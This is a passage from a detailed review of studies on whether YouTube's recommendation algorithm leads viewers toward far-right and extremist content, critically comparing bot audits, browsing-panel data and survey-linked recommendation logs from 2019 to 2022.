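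The second claim was that the algorithm prefers right-wing content. Overall, left-wing and centrist channels gained recommendations and right-wing channels lost them. Still, the Partisan Right was among the groups that gained most. It gained a net 16.9 million recommendations from other right-leaning groups and lost a net 2.9 million to the Partisan Left. The gap between large media organisations and independent YouTubers was clearer than the gap between left and right. Social Justice channels, for instance, sent the centre-left mainstream about 5.2 million more recommendations a day than they received from it, and socialist channels also had a net loss.

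The third was that the algorithm exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out. But White Identitarian and Conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations from any group, and recommendations led viewers away from them instead. People watching conspiracy videos saw 5.5 million more recommendations for the Partisan Right than Partisan Right viewers saw for conspiracy videos, and many of the recommendations on White Identitarian channels were for non-political channels.

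Conspiracy channels had about twice as many views as White Identitarian ones, despite apparently getting no traffic from recommendations. Their viewers may have come from subscriptions, searches, links on other websites, or personalised recommendations that the program couldn't see. The study's data can't show which, and only personalised recommendations would support the critics.

The fourth claim was that recommendations lead viewers of mainstream and centre-left channels to the extreme right. Ledwich and Zaitsev rejected it because the right-wing channel that gained most was Fox News, which received more than half of all recommendations from other channels to the Partisan Right. They suggested that Fox received so many because the right has few other mainstream outlets, while traffic on the left is spread across many.

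Ledwich and Zaitsev's rejection of the claim depends on how one reads it. They describe extreme right-wing content as "content that aims to disparage left-wing or centrist narratives", and they define the Partisan Right as channels that support Trump and criticise only Democrats. If their description is taken literally, the 11 per cent of recommendations that went from the centre-left mainstream to the Partisan Right would be evidence for the claim. Their rejection is reasonable, because few people would call Fox News a rabbit hole in the sense that Tufekci meant, but the data are much clearer evidence against a path to white nationalism than against a path to the partisan right.

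Ledwich and Zaitsev also argued that YouTube's purges of extremist channels might be a mistake, because banned creators move to sites such as BitChute, where no algorithm steers their audience back towards the centre. This argument holds only if YouTube steers existing viewers of extreme content towards the centre, and the study is least able to estimate the recommendations those viewers receive.

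### The dispute over logged-out data

Ledwich announced the paper on Twitter in stronger terms than the paper used. According to Tubefilter, he wrote that the algorithm "has a deradicalizing influence" and "DESTROYS" conspiracy theorists and white identitarians. He also attacked Kevin Roose by name.

Critics replied within days. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who had spent a year studying radicalisation on YouTube with his students, objected that the study included no users and so had no model of how they behave. It had examined the sidebar for a sample of channels but left out the homepage. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," he wrote. Quartz reported that Tufekci, whose essay the paper criticises, mocked "anyone pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in". Roose said that researchers had to follow personal, logged-in accounts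 over time, because that is how people experience YouTube.

Ledwich and Zaitsev anticipated this objection in their paper. They didn't expect recommendations to differ drastically between anonymous and logged-in viewers, because it would be strange for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to the two groups. But a system can apply the same criteria to everyone and still recommend different videos to different people, as YouTube's 2016 formula did.

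In the blog post *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, Sancho McCann pointed out that the paper Ledwich and Zaitsev cited for their confidence, by Zhao and colleagues, describes recommendations that depend on watch history. Ledwich and Zaitsev nearly concede the point in their limitations section, where they say they had noticed recommendations becoming more specific after each video watched. They add that YouTube still mixed in mainstream channels on a personal account, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

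Quartz reported that Ledwich and Zaitsev replied to Narayanan on Medium by citing "real-world feedback" from conspiracy theorists, who were complaining that the algorithm sent their traffic to Fox News. These complaints are consistent with the study, and creators can see in their own statistics where their views come from. But people who lose traffic have a reason to complain whatever the cause, and a fall in an extreme channel's total traffic could hide a rise among a few susceptible viewers.

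Ledwich made a better argument in an interview summarised in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The YouTube ‘radicalization engine’ debate continues* (2020). He said that much of the research cited in support of the radicalisation theory had also used anonymous data, partly because personal data are so hard to get. This was true of Ribeiro and colleagues' random walks. If not logging in is a reason to dismiss Ledwich and Zaitsev's study, it is equally a reason to dismiss a logged-out crawl that does reach the alt-right. Narayanan's view was consistent with this, because he and his students had decided that outsiders have "no good way" to study radicalisation quantitatively. Ledwich's argument shows that the limitation applies to research on both sides, but it doesn't make anonymous recommendations evidence about personalised ones.

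Sidebar recommendations depend partly on the current video, so a chain from a conservative video to an angrier one and then to a white nationalist one could appear without any viewing history. If YouTube had been offering white nationalist videos to everyone who watched Fox News, Ledwich and Zaitsev would have found them. Some critics therefore overstated the limits of studying logged-out viewers. Tubefilter, for example, wrote that the algorithm is incapable of leading such a viewer to increasingly radical content.

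McCann's version of the conclusion seems about right. He rewrote the paper's abstract to limit every claim to new YouTube users with no viewing history. For them, he accepted that the algorithm favours mainstream media and cable news over independent channels and actively discourages visits to extremist ones. He thought this finding valuable because YouTube publishes so little about what it recommends. But he would not extend it to what the algorithm does as it learns about a person, or to how that person responds.

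Ledwich described his subject as the "late 2019 algorithm", so the data come from after YouTube's January 2019 change. That change might explain why there were almost no recommendations to conspiracy channels. CJR noted that some people made this argument at the time.

Zaitsev was more cautious than Ledwich. "We don't really claim that it does deradicalize," she told the newsletter FFWD, according to Tubefilter, adding that it was a leap to say that the algorithm radicalises. She later denied that she was distancing herself from him. The two took up their critics' main objection in a follow-up study with Laukemper, *Radical bubbles on YouTube?*, which used bots with content preferences and a watch history. Other researchers later ran experiments to test whether logging in makes a difference.

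### Germany: more popular and less political

Other audits without viewing histories can at least show whether recommendations also lead toward mainstream content outside the United States. After a fatal stabbing in the German city of Chemnitz in 2018 led to far-right riots, the New York Times reported that people looking for news about it on YouTube had been getting far-right tirades. Heuer, Hoch and colleagues (2021) started from that accusation in *Auditing the Biases Enacted by YouTube for Political Topics in Germany*, and followed chains of ten recommendations to see where political searches led.

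Hendrik Heuer described the method in a talk, *Rage Against The Machine Learning*. In May 2019, a bot searched YouTube for one of nine political topics, which came from a telephone poll on the issues Germans considered most pressing. It opened one of the top ten results at random. It then watched for a random number of seconds and picked one of the top ten sidebar recommendations, repeating these two steps until it had followed ten recommendations. The bot did this 150 times, clearing its cookies before each run.

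The videos quickly became more popular. The first had a median of 9,500 views, while the tenth recommendation had almost 300,000. They also stopped being about politics. Three people who didn't know the research question watched a sample and rated how closely each video related to the topic. The median rating fell from 8 for the first video to 0.83 for the fifth recommendation and was 1 for the tenth. The later videos were happier and less sad, although the raters agreed less about happiness than about the topic.

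Heuer concluded that YouTube was not pushing people towards extreme content. The ratings support this only indirectly, because the raters scored topic and mood, not extremism. A chain of recommendations that leads to popular entertainment is unlikely to be a far-right rabbit hole, but Heuer said he couldn't rule one out for people who actively look for fringe content.

The German audit found that recommendations led towards popular videos, whereas Ledwich and Zaitsev reported that they led towards mainstream news. The two results are still fairly compatible, since the American study also found many recommendations leading from fringe channels to non-political ones. German law requires broadcasters to give important political and social groups a fair chance to be heard. In *Warum YouTubes KI gefährlich ist und was wir dagegen tun können*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Heuer (2022) argued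 that a system which favours whatever is already popular may suppress minority opinions, and that this could be a more pressing problem than filter bubbles.

### France: away from the broadcasters

The French result is much less like the American one. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, studied the national news section of YouTube in France from 17 January to 10 April 2022, the day of the first round of the presidential election. Their bots opened the section in a fresh browser, played a random video for about five minutes, and let autoplay choose four more. They did this over 12,000 times and saved 1.31 million recommendations, about twenty for each video. The researchers labelled the 1,000 most recommended sources, which accounted for 89.6 per cent of those recommendations.

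Established news outlets lost ground as the sessions went on:

| Source of the recommended videos | Beside the first video | Beside the fifth video |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 96,000 | 74,000 |
| Radio | 63,000 | 50,000 |
| Online news sites | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Print press | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| YouTube creators and politicians | 51,000 | 65,000 |

Figeac and colleagues conclude that YouTube privileges its own creators over established journalism, even for someone with no viewing history, but their counts fit a weaker claim. Among the recommendations beside the first video, the four kinds of news outlet together appeared about four times as often as the creators and politicians combined. The bots also started in a section full of news outlets, so almost any movement into the rest of YouTube would have reduced the outlets' share. Showing that YouTube privileges the creators would require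 knowing how much of the news viewing on French YouTube they already had.

Among politicians' videos, YouTube overwhelmingly recommended those from the far left and the far right. The paper reports 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, against 1,415 for the moderate left, centre and moderate right combined. The first two figures can't be right, because the politicians are a subset of the YouTube creators, who had only about 303,000 recommendations in all. The sample sizes for the statistical models, which do add up to the total of 1.31 million, give about 88,000 for the far left, 15,000 for the far right and 1,000 for the three moderate groups. On those numbers, about one recommendation in 15 was for a far-left politician and one in 87 for a far-right one.

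The imbalance is still enormous, but the algorithm isn't necessarily the cause. The far-left group includes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, one of the country's best-known politicians, who came third in that election. Moderate politicians may have put fewer videos on YouTube or attracted fewer viewers there. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their design whether the recommendations amplify the supply of videos or only reflect it. They also labelled only the 1,000 most recommended sources, which can undercount moderates. Recommendations of a centrist whom YouTube seldom recommended would be left out of the count, among the roughly 136,000 that led to unlabelled sources.

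The imbalance was there from the first video and grew only slightly afterwards. But when the bot had just watched a far-right video, the odds of a far-right recommendation were about 14 times the baseline, which Figeac and colleagues call a moderate effect.

Other checks of the news section found mostly established outlets. Before the German election of 2021, 5,096 volunteers ran a program that saved their recommendations for the research group AlgorithmWatch. Kayser-Bril reported in *YouTube cleaned its ‘news’ section… with content from Axel Springer* that eight of the ten channels that appeared most were traditional broadcasters, whether or not the volunteers had logged in. The other two were a weather channel and a channel belonging to YouTubers who had told their audience about the project. In 2018, 40 employees of the French media regulator collected recommendations for ten days, and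 only one of the 20 most recommended channels belonged to a YouTuber.

These results conflict less with the French audit than the audit's title suggests. In 2022, a new viewer who opened a French news video also saw mainly television and radio outlets in the sidebar. Autoplay then led away from those outlets, but even beside the fifth video, they and other news organisations together still had more than twice as many recommendations as creators and politicians.

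## Browsing records from 2016 to 2019 (Hosseinmardi and others, 2021)

Browsing records show what people watched, unlike recommendations collected by a program. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) used records from January 2016 to December 2019 in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. The research company Nielsen collected them by logging the web use of a panel of Americans on desktop and laptop computers.

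### The panel and the labels

The study covers the 309,813 panel members who opened YouTube at least once. They watched videos 21.4 million times, an average of about 69 times each. Nielsen logged the address of every page they visited, on YouTube and elsewhere, and how long it was on screen. The researchers could therefore compare what people watched on YouTube with the news they read on other sites.

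Like other browsing logs, these records don't show recommendations or subscriptions. They also leave out phones, which is a big gap. In a separate Nielsen panel, 40 per cent of mobile users visited YouTube in a given month, compared with 20 per cent of desktop users. According to Google figures cited by Munger and Phillips, mobile devices accounted for 60 per cent of YouTube viewing in January 2018.

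Hosseinmardi and colleagues merged the channel labels from the two studies described above, by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev, into six groups: far left, left, centre, anti-woke, right and far right. The anti-woke group combines the Intellectual Dark Web with the "Anti-SJW" channels and a few men's rights channels, which all oppose progressive social justice movements and left-leaning institutions. Joe Rogan's channel is therefore labelled anti-woke, while alt-right channels are labelled far right. The labels cover 974 channels, and every video has its channel's label, even if the video isn't about politics.

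About a fifth of the videos had disappeared from YouTube when the researchers looked them up, including everything from the banned conspiracy channel Infowars. The researchers trained a program to predict the missing political labels from information such as the other videos watched in the same sitting and the political slant of the news sites the viewer had visited. It did well on videos whose labels they knew. But if the program labels a video far right partly because its viewer reads far-right websites, it will tend to confirm one of the study's main findings, that far-right viewers read far-right websites. How much this matters depends on how many far-right videos the program labeled.

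### A small audience that watched more

News of any kind made up 11 per cent of the time people spent watching YouTube, and the 974 labelled channels made up 3.3 per cent. For each month, the researchers assigned everyone who had watched at least one minute of those channels to one of six "communities" according to what they mostly watched. The left community was the largest, with 0.63 per cent of users. The far-right community had 0.05 per cent, or at most 155 people from the panel in an average month.

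The far-right community peaked at the end of 2016 and then shrank slightly, but its videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 per cent in 2016 to 0.30 per cent in 2019, faster than news in general. Roughly the same number of people were therefore watching considerably more. The anti-woke community started about as small as the far right but grew larger than the right and almost as large as the centre. Its share of viewing time more than tripled, from 0.31 to 1.02 per cent.

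Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that 335,209 Americans watched some far-right content in an average month and 764,405 watched some anti-woke content, though both groups were small percentages of YouTube's audience. Members of these two communities typically spent up to nearly twice as long watching political videos on YouTube as members of the left, centre and right communities.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*, described a "small but growing" far-right echo chamber. The published version calls far-right viewers a "small and stable percentage of news consumers". The change may come from the labels or from counting people instead of hours. Both versions report no evidence that recommendations caused far-right viewing.

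Most people stayed in the same community from one month to the next. More than 70 per cent of them got at least four-fifths of their political viewing from a single group of channels. This figure may overstate their loyalty, because one minute a month was enough to count as a news consumer, and someone who watches only one political video necessarily gets all of their political viewing from one group. The researchers report that their main results held under stricter definitions.

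Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who, for the first time, watched several videos of the same kind in one sitting. After such a run of four far-right videos, people's far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds a day more than it did among similar people who never watched more than one in a sitting. The difference was much larger for anti-woke videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that people may watch four in a row because they are already interested, so the run may not have caused the increase.

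### Who moved to the far right

The monthly records also give the chance that a member of one community would be in another a month later:

| Community this month | Chance of being anti-woke next month | Chance of being far right next month |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2% | under 1% |
| Centre | 3% | 1% |
| Anti-woke | (stayed) | 2% |
| Right | 5% | 4% |
| Far right | 6% | (stayed) |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the idea that anti-woke channels are a gateway to the far right. The best evidence for this is a comparison with viewers of right-wing channels, which Ribeiro and colleagues' study didn't include. In the panel, these viewers were twice as likely as anti-woke viewers to be in the far-right community a month later.

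However, anti-woke viewers were more likely to move to the far right than viewers of the centre or the left, and 2 per cent a month isn't obviously small. If a different 2 per cent moved each month, about a fifth of the community would spend at least a month in the far right within a year. The real figure is probably lower, because some people will have moved more than once.

According to the paper, the far right is also the anti-woke community's largest source of new members. The far right did have a higher rate of moving there, at 6 per cent compared with 2 per cent for the left, but the left probably supplied more people. Its community was more than twelve times as large, so roughly four times as many people would have moved from the left as from the far right.

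### How people reached far-right videos

To find out how people got to a video, the researchers looked at the page they had visited immediately before it.

| Videos | Another YouTube video | YouTube homepage | Search | Channel page | Another website | Video or homepage combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40% | 11% | 10% | 3% | 34% | 51% |
| Centre | 32% | 9% | 14% | 2% | 40% | 41% |
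| Anti-woke | 39% | 12% | 7% | 4% | 36% | 51% |
| Right | 38% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 40% | 45% |
| Far right | 36% | 8% | 6% | 7% | 41% | 44% |

Another website was the most common route to far-right videos, at 41 per cent. When that site was a news site, it was a right-wing or far-right one, such as Fox News, Breitbart or Infowars, about half the time for right and far-right videos together. (Chen and colleagues later examined the same routes with data from 2020.)

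Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute nearly 55 per cent of far-right views to the homepage, searches and other websites, which they count as routes other than recommendations. But YouTube fills the homepage with recommendations. Views from the homepage and from other videos, which recommendations could have produced, together make up 44 per cent of far-right views. That share is large but smaller than for left-wing videos, so the far right doesn't seem to have depended unusually heavily on recommendations.

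The true share could be higher or lower than 44 per cent. People often keep several tabs open, and if they read another website before clicking a video that YouTube suggested, they appear to have reached the video from that website. But people can also move between videos by clicking a link in the first video's description rather than a recommendation.

The table also doesn't distinguish a person's first far-right video from their hundredth. Suppose someone follows a link from Breitbart to a far-right video and then watches nine more that YouTube suggests. Nine of the ten views come from another video, although no recommendation brought that person to the far right. Equally, a single recommendation could introduce someone to far-right videos that they then visit for years through bookmarks and links. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*,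 a later experimental study, similarly points out that this kind of evidence does not rule out that recommendations first exposed people to the content.

### Did videos get more extreme during a session?

If recommendations pull people towards the far right, far-right videos should become more common the longer someone keeps watching, because YouTube has had more chances to suggest them. To test this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues divided the records into 8.6 million sessions. A session ended if the viewer didn't open another YouTube page within an hour of opening a video, or within ten minutes of opening any other YouTube page.

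For sessions of at least 20 videos, they gave each video a position between 0 (the first in the session) and 1 (the last):

position = (i − 1) / (M − 1)

where *i* is the video's place in the order and *M* is the number of videos in the session. In a session of 21 videos, the eleventh has position 0.5. They then looked at where the videos of each political group fell. If YouTube were leading people to the far right within a session, far-right videos would cluster near 1. Instead, all the groups were spread almost evenly, and far-right videos were slightly more common near the start.

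The share of every kind of political video was lower in longer sessions, apparently because those sessions contain more music, entertainment and other non-news videos. Within a session, the shares stayed about level. The University of Pennsylvania confuses these two results in its summary of the study, writing that all six groups became less frequent "as sessions progressed".

The first result is good evidence against the idea that viewers commonly go from news to white nationalist videos in one sitting. The comparison of short and long sessions is weaker evidence, because the two kinds of session may come from different people. Someone who plays music all day, for example, has very long sessions with hardly any politics, whatever YouTube recommends. The paper's chart also leaves out sessions of 30 videos or more, which were only 2 per cent of sessions but must have contained roughly a quarter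 of all the videos watched.

Even the first result could hide some movement towards the far right, because it averages over all viewers. Suppose regular viewers of far-right channels watch 400 far-right videos in the first half of their sessions and 300 in the second, while newcomers watch 100 in the first half and 200 in the second because YouTube leads them to more. The total is 500 in each half, so the graph is flat.

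Comparing the beginning and end of each session would also miss slow change. Caleb Cain's viewing shifted over years, and someone whose homepage gets a little more extreme each month could show no change within any single session. The comparison is also impossible for the 80 per cent of sessions that consisted of a single video.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that their evidence cannot rule out recommendations as a cause of far-right viewing, and that it applies to the population as a whole, not to individuals or small groups. Hosseinmardi also said in *What big data reveals about online extremism* (2021), a University of Pennsylvania article, "I can't claim that there's no fault for any platform".

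### An audience that was already there

Munger and Phillips propose that supply and demand, rather than recommendations, explain the far right's audience. On the supply side, YouTube made political video extremely cheap to produce. One person with a webcam can make an hour of it in an hour, without working their way up at a television station. Fans can pay creators directly, through donations during live streams or monthly subscriptions on sites such as Patreon, where Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month. A creator can therefore make a living from a small but devoted audience.

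On the demand side, Munger and Phillips point to people, especially young men, who have lost jobs and social ties and have a lot of free time. Videos suit them because they can listen while driving or working, and the communities around a channel offer some of the company they lack. The 2019 working paper, in a line Ribeiro quotes, says that "the audience already existed", and such people may have wanted far-right media before any existed in a form they liked.

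The working paper called the opposing view the "Zombie Bite" theory, in which YouTube's algorithm learned to show people far-right videos because this kept them watching, and the videos radicalised them. Munger and Phillips objected that this revives the "hypodermic needle" model of the 1930s and 1940s, in which media inject ideas into a passive public, and which later research repeatedly discredited. In *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, Ng, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2023) summarise them as complaining that most research had played down users' own choices.

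Munger and Phillips studied 35 right-wing channels, which they divided into conservative, alt-lite and alt-right. Views of the alt-lite and alt-right channels rose until 2017 and then fell steeply, even though the channels were uploading more videos. Views of conservative channels such as Ben Shapiro's kept growing or levelled off. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had watched the alt-lite and alt-right only because little else on YouTube was close to their politics, and left when more conventional conservatives arrived.

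Munger and Phillips argue that the algorithm doesn't seem to explain the decline, because YouTube began to demote far-right content only in January 2019. But YouTube had already limited recommendations of supremacist videos in 2017, the year the decline began, so the decline could be evidence that recommendations had mattered. They present their explanation as a hypothesis and allow that earlier changes to the recommender may have hurt the far right.

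The view counts also have problems. YouTube publishes a running total for each video, not the date of each view. When Munger and Phillips collected the totals again in May 2020, old conservative videos had gained so many views that the earlier trends were hard to see. Ribeiro pointed out that three of the five most-viewed alt-right channels in his data had been banned, so leaving them out of a later sample could make viewing seem to fall. The Nielsen panel only partly supports a decline, because the number of far-right viewers fell slightly after 2016 but far-right viewing time grew.

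Ribeiro agreed that the "Zombie Bite" theory was too simple, but he didn't think supply and demand could explain why so many commenters had moved from milder channels to the alt-right. It looked to him more like channels drawing in new people than white supremacists finding channels that suited them. The panel data can't settle this either, because someone who joins the far-right community in March may have held the same views in February or may have been persuaded by a video.

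In a blog post, *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger asks how different the outcome for Cain would have been if YouTube had played one show after another, like Fox News, or if Cain had watched one Stefan Molyneux video and then binged all the others. He answers, "Not very different, I'd wager!" He may well be right about the years after Cain found Molyneux, but the thought experiment starts too late to cover the recommendation through which Cain remembered finding him.

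Several of the panel's results fit Munger and Phillips's account. Members of the far-right community were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, and anti-woke viewers were 2.2 times as likely. Many people came to far-right videos from other sites, communities were fairly stable, and viewing sessions didn't drift to the right.

Most of these findings are also consistent with an algorithm that gives people more of what they already like. Such an algorithm would recommend far-right videos to people who read far-right websites and keep them in the same community. It would do this from the start of a session, so their viewing would not drift as the session went on. It could also explain why the number of viewers stayed roughly the same while the amount they watched grew. It is harder to explain the views that came from other websites this way, because those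 viewers reached the video without a recommendation.

Munger and Phillips accept that the algorithm plays this part. They count recommendations among the things that help creators find an audience, and credit YouTube with matching supply and demand efficiently. But they dispute that the algorithm changes what people want. Measuring how much it adds to existing demand would require knowing what the same people would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi and a partly different team later tried to estimate this with bots.

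### Do creators lead or follow?

Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, tried to separate supply from demand by looking at which changes first. They also measured whether people's attitudes had changed, which the Nielsen panel couldn't show. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained records of what they watched on YouTube in between. For two of five issues (race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change), each person answered whether they would support groups on their own side that broke the law or used violence. "Extreme" in this study therefore means willing to support such methods for any cause, left or right.

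The researchers took the larger of each person's two shifts and classed 158 people, whose shift was well above average, as having become more extreme. They compared the 52 of these who had watched enough videos to analyse with 286 people whose attitudes had changed little. Choosing the larger of two shifts probably puts some people in the more extreme group by chance. The average shift chosen this way was 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the average on any single issue was about 0.1.

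A program then counted words in the videos' titles and transcripts that express anger, grievance and four other traits associated with extremism. The people who became more extreme had watched videos with 6.8 per cent more anger and 13 per cent more grievance. But both measures fell over the year in the videos these people watched, which would be unexpected if increasingly angry videos were changing their minds.

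The channels that this group watched heavily produced videos with 39.8 per cent more anger than the channels it watched less. But 70 per cent of the heavily watched channels were news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC, compared with 34 per cent of the others, which included more entertainment, such as *The Kelly Clarkson Show*. News about wars and abortion bans naturally contains more angry words than a celebrity talk show.

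Chandio and Nithyanand used a Granger test to see whether creators lead or follow their viewers. The test checks whether the past values of one series, such as the daily amount of anger in new videos, improve predictions of another, such as the anger in what people watch, beyond what the second series' own past can predict. For the group that became more extreme, the amounts of anger, language about power, and language about outsiders in new videos helped to predict the amounts in what people watched. The reverse was true only for anger. The researchers conclude that creators mostly lead, with a feedback loop for anger.

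This is weak evidence against the idea that demand came first. Both series respond to the news, and if channels cover an event a few days before most people catch up with it, production will seem to lead demand. The feedback result is also odd, because 52 people could not have made CNN angrier on their own. Either they represent a much larger audience, or they and the channels were reacting to the same events.

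Some of the results may also be due to chance. The researchers ran 24 comparisons, reported the time lag that gave the strongest result for each, and found six significant results. If they tried lags of one to five days, chance alone could have produced one to five of the six. Because Chandio and Nithyanand had no record of what YouTube recommended, they couldn't tell whether people had found the angrier videos themselves or YouTube had suggested them.

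## Recommendations shown to 1,181 people in 2020 (Chen and others, 2023)

Chen and colleagues recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in the second half of 2020 and, unlike Hosseinmardi and colleagues, what YouTube recommended to them. They also surveyed the same people about their attitudes. They found that YouTube rarely recommended extreme channels beside ordinary videos, but often did so beside videos from extreme channels.

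### The volunteers and the extension

The survey company YouGov questioned 4,000 members of its panel. Half were a nationally representative sample. Another 1,000 had expressed strong resentment of black people and women in a large election survey in 2018, and the last 1,000 said they used YouTube several times a day or almost constantly. Chen and colleagues added these two groups because they seemed especially likely to come across extreme channels. YouGov weighted the answers so that the whole sample resembled the adult population.

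Respondents who used Chrome or Firefox could earn extra money by installing the researchers' browser extension. In the representative sample, 778 people installed it, as did 306 of the heavy YouTube users but only 97 of the 1,000 resentful respondents. Weighting can restore a group to its proper size, but it can't make up for the missing data on what the people who declined were watching. Weighting also left a political imbalance. According to the study's supplement, 20 per cent of the people who installed the extension were Republicans, compared with 31 per cent of everyone surveyed. Most of the extreme channels are right-wing, so the study probably underestimates their audience.

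The extension ran from 21 July to 31 December, for a median of 133 days per person. It logged the pages people opened and which browser tab was active. The researchers extracted 8.3 million recommendations from the YouTube pages it saved. To check whether people avoided embarrassing videos once they knew the extension was recording them, the researchers compared this data with browser history from the three months before installation. They found no discernible change in the share of time people spent on extreme channels.

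The saved pages also showed whether people subscribed to the channels they watched, because the button under a YouTube video reads "Subscribed" for subscribers and "Subscribe" for everyone else.

Chen and others sorted channels using lists compiled by earlier researchers, watchdogs and a journalist. The 322 alternative channels include the Intellectual Dark Web, the alt-lite, and men's rights and "Anti-SJW" channels. Steven Crowder's channel is in this group, as is Joe Rogan's, which accounted for 26 per cent of the time participants spent watching alternative channels. The 290 extremist channels include those of Stefan Molyneux and of white nationalists such as David Duke. Some extremist channels were no longer on YouTube when the study began, and participants watched only 55 of the 290.

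### A small audience with a few very heavy viewers

Over the five months, 15.4 per cent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6.1 per cent, or about 72 people, watched one from an extremist channel. Mainstream news channels reached 43.5 per cent. Alternative channels still received 3.0 per cent of all video views, close to the 3.6 per cent for mainstream news, because their viewers watched more of their videos on average. Extremist channels received 0.5 per cent.

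About seven people, or 0.6 per cent of participants, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels, so any average for extremist viewing depends heavily on who those seven were. For alternative channels, the figure was 1.7 per cent, or about 20 people. The heaviest viewers of alternative channels watched a median of 29 hours of YouTube a week, while most participants watched only a few minutes. For mainstream news, 3.8 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of views.

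People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7 per cent of views of extremist videos, and people who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 92.9 per cent of views of alternative videos. People who subscribed to the specific channel they were watching accounted for 54.7 and 60.8 per cent of these views, respectively.

Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), a university summary of the study, mistakenly presents these last two figures as shares of viewers. Only 39.0 per cent of the people who saw an alternative video watched one from an alternative channel they subscribed to. The equivalent share for extremist videos was 51.7 per cent. Non-subscribers were therefore a large part of the audience, but they watched very little. Non-subscribers who saw an extremist video spent an average of about two seconds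 a week on such videos, compared with nearly 15 minutes for subscribers.

### Attitudes recorded two years earlier

In the 2018 election survey, 851 of the participants had answered two questions about hostile sexism. One was whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. People with higher scores spent much more time on alternative and extremist channels in 2020, but no more time on mainstream news.

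The researchers assumed in their statistical model that each additional point on the five-point scale multiplies expected viewing time by the same amount. For alternative channels the coefficient is 1.71, so each point multiplies viewing by e^1.71, or about 5.5. Predicted viewing for an otherwise typical person rises from 0.4 minutes a week at the bottom of the scale to 383 minutes at the top. The top figure has a plausible range of 76 to 1,933 minutes and is about six times what the average subscriber to these channels watched. It is better read as a sign that viewing rises steeply along the scale than as an estimate of how much the most sexist respondents watch.

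The study can't really separate hostile sexism from racial resentment. Each predicts viewing when it is the only attitude in the model, but the two are highly correlated (0.84). When Chen and colleagues also controlled for party, the coefficient for time on extremist channels fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The result for alternative channels weakened less.

Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that they interpret the relationship as a sign that people are seeking this content out. Viewing in 2020 can't have caused the answers people gave in 2018, but earlier viewing, such as in 2016, could have. The researchers acknowledge that YouTube may have introduced some participants to these channels, and increased their resentment, before they were surveyed. Aaron Shaw, whose commentary *Social media, extremism, and radicalization* (2023) appeared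 alongside the study, agreed that the study couldn't rule this out.

### Four conditions for a rabbit hole

Earlier fears about rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues argued, rested on anecdotes and lacked a precise definition. They set four conditions and counted how many visits to videos remained after each:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
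| 2. The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| 3. The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| 4. The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The first condition includes a click by a fan of David Duke on another of his videos. The second excludes that click because it requires a move to a more extreme type of channel, either from mainstream news or another ordinary channel to an alternative or extremist one, or from an alternative channel to an extremist one. This condition removes more than half of the visits.

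The third condition excludes visits to channels the viewer already subscribed to. If a subscriber to Steven Crowder is watching a cookery video and clicks on a recommendation for his latest episode, they move to a more extreme type of channel, but one they had already chosen. This condition removes more than two-thirds of the remaining visits but only about one in eight of the remaining people, so most of those people had at least once clicked on a recommendation for a channel they didn't subscribe to.

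The fourth condition excludes the same person if the suggestion is for another alternative channel, such as Tim Pool's, even if they have never heard of him. It would not exclude a suggestion for an extremist channel unless they subscribed to one. This leaves 0.01 per cent of visits, made by 3.0 per cent of participants (about 35 people). About 12 people, or 1.0 per cent of participants, reached an extremist channel this way.

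Chen and colleagues describe three of the paths that ended at extremist channels. One person searched for the right-wing commentator Dinesh D'Souza, watched a video from his channel, and followed a recommendation to PragerU, which makes short conservative videos. Another went from a video by English Heritage to one called "Stop The Steal.us" on an alternative channel, and then to an extremist channel's video about supposed fraud in the 2020 election. The third watched a WIRED video about the races of Middle-earth and then clicked on a video about Celts and Vikings in ancient Ireland, from a channel on the extremist list.

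Only the second closely resembles the journey Tufekci described. The definition is strict about subscriptions but otherwise lenient, because a single click is enough, whatever the video is about and even if the person never returns to the channel. Like Hosseinmardi and colleagues, the researchers found no drift towards these channels as viewing sessions went on.

### Beside an extremist video

Beside extremist videos, however, 41.1 per cent of recommendations led to another extremist video, and 54.3 per cent led to either an extremist or an alternative one. People were more likely to follow these recommendations, which made up 73.8 per cent of all recommendations followed from extremist videos, than the others. Beside alternative videos, 47.9 per cent of recommendations led to other alternative videos.

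These percentages include further videos from the same channel, so they don't show how often YouTube introduced viewers to a new channel, but they are far above the extremist channels' 0.5 per cent share of viewing. They hardly affect the rabbit hole count, because the second condition excludes every move from one extremist video to another. Someone could see one extremist video by accident, spend the next month watching whatever YouTube suggested beside it, and add only one visit to the count.

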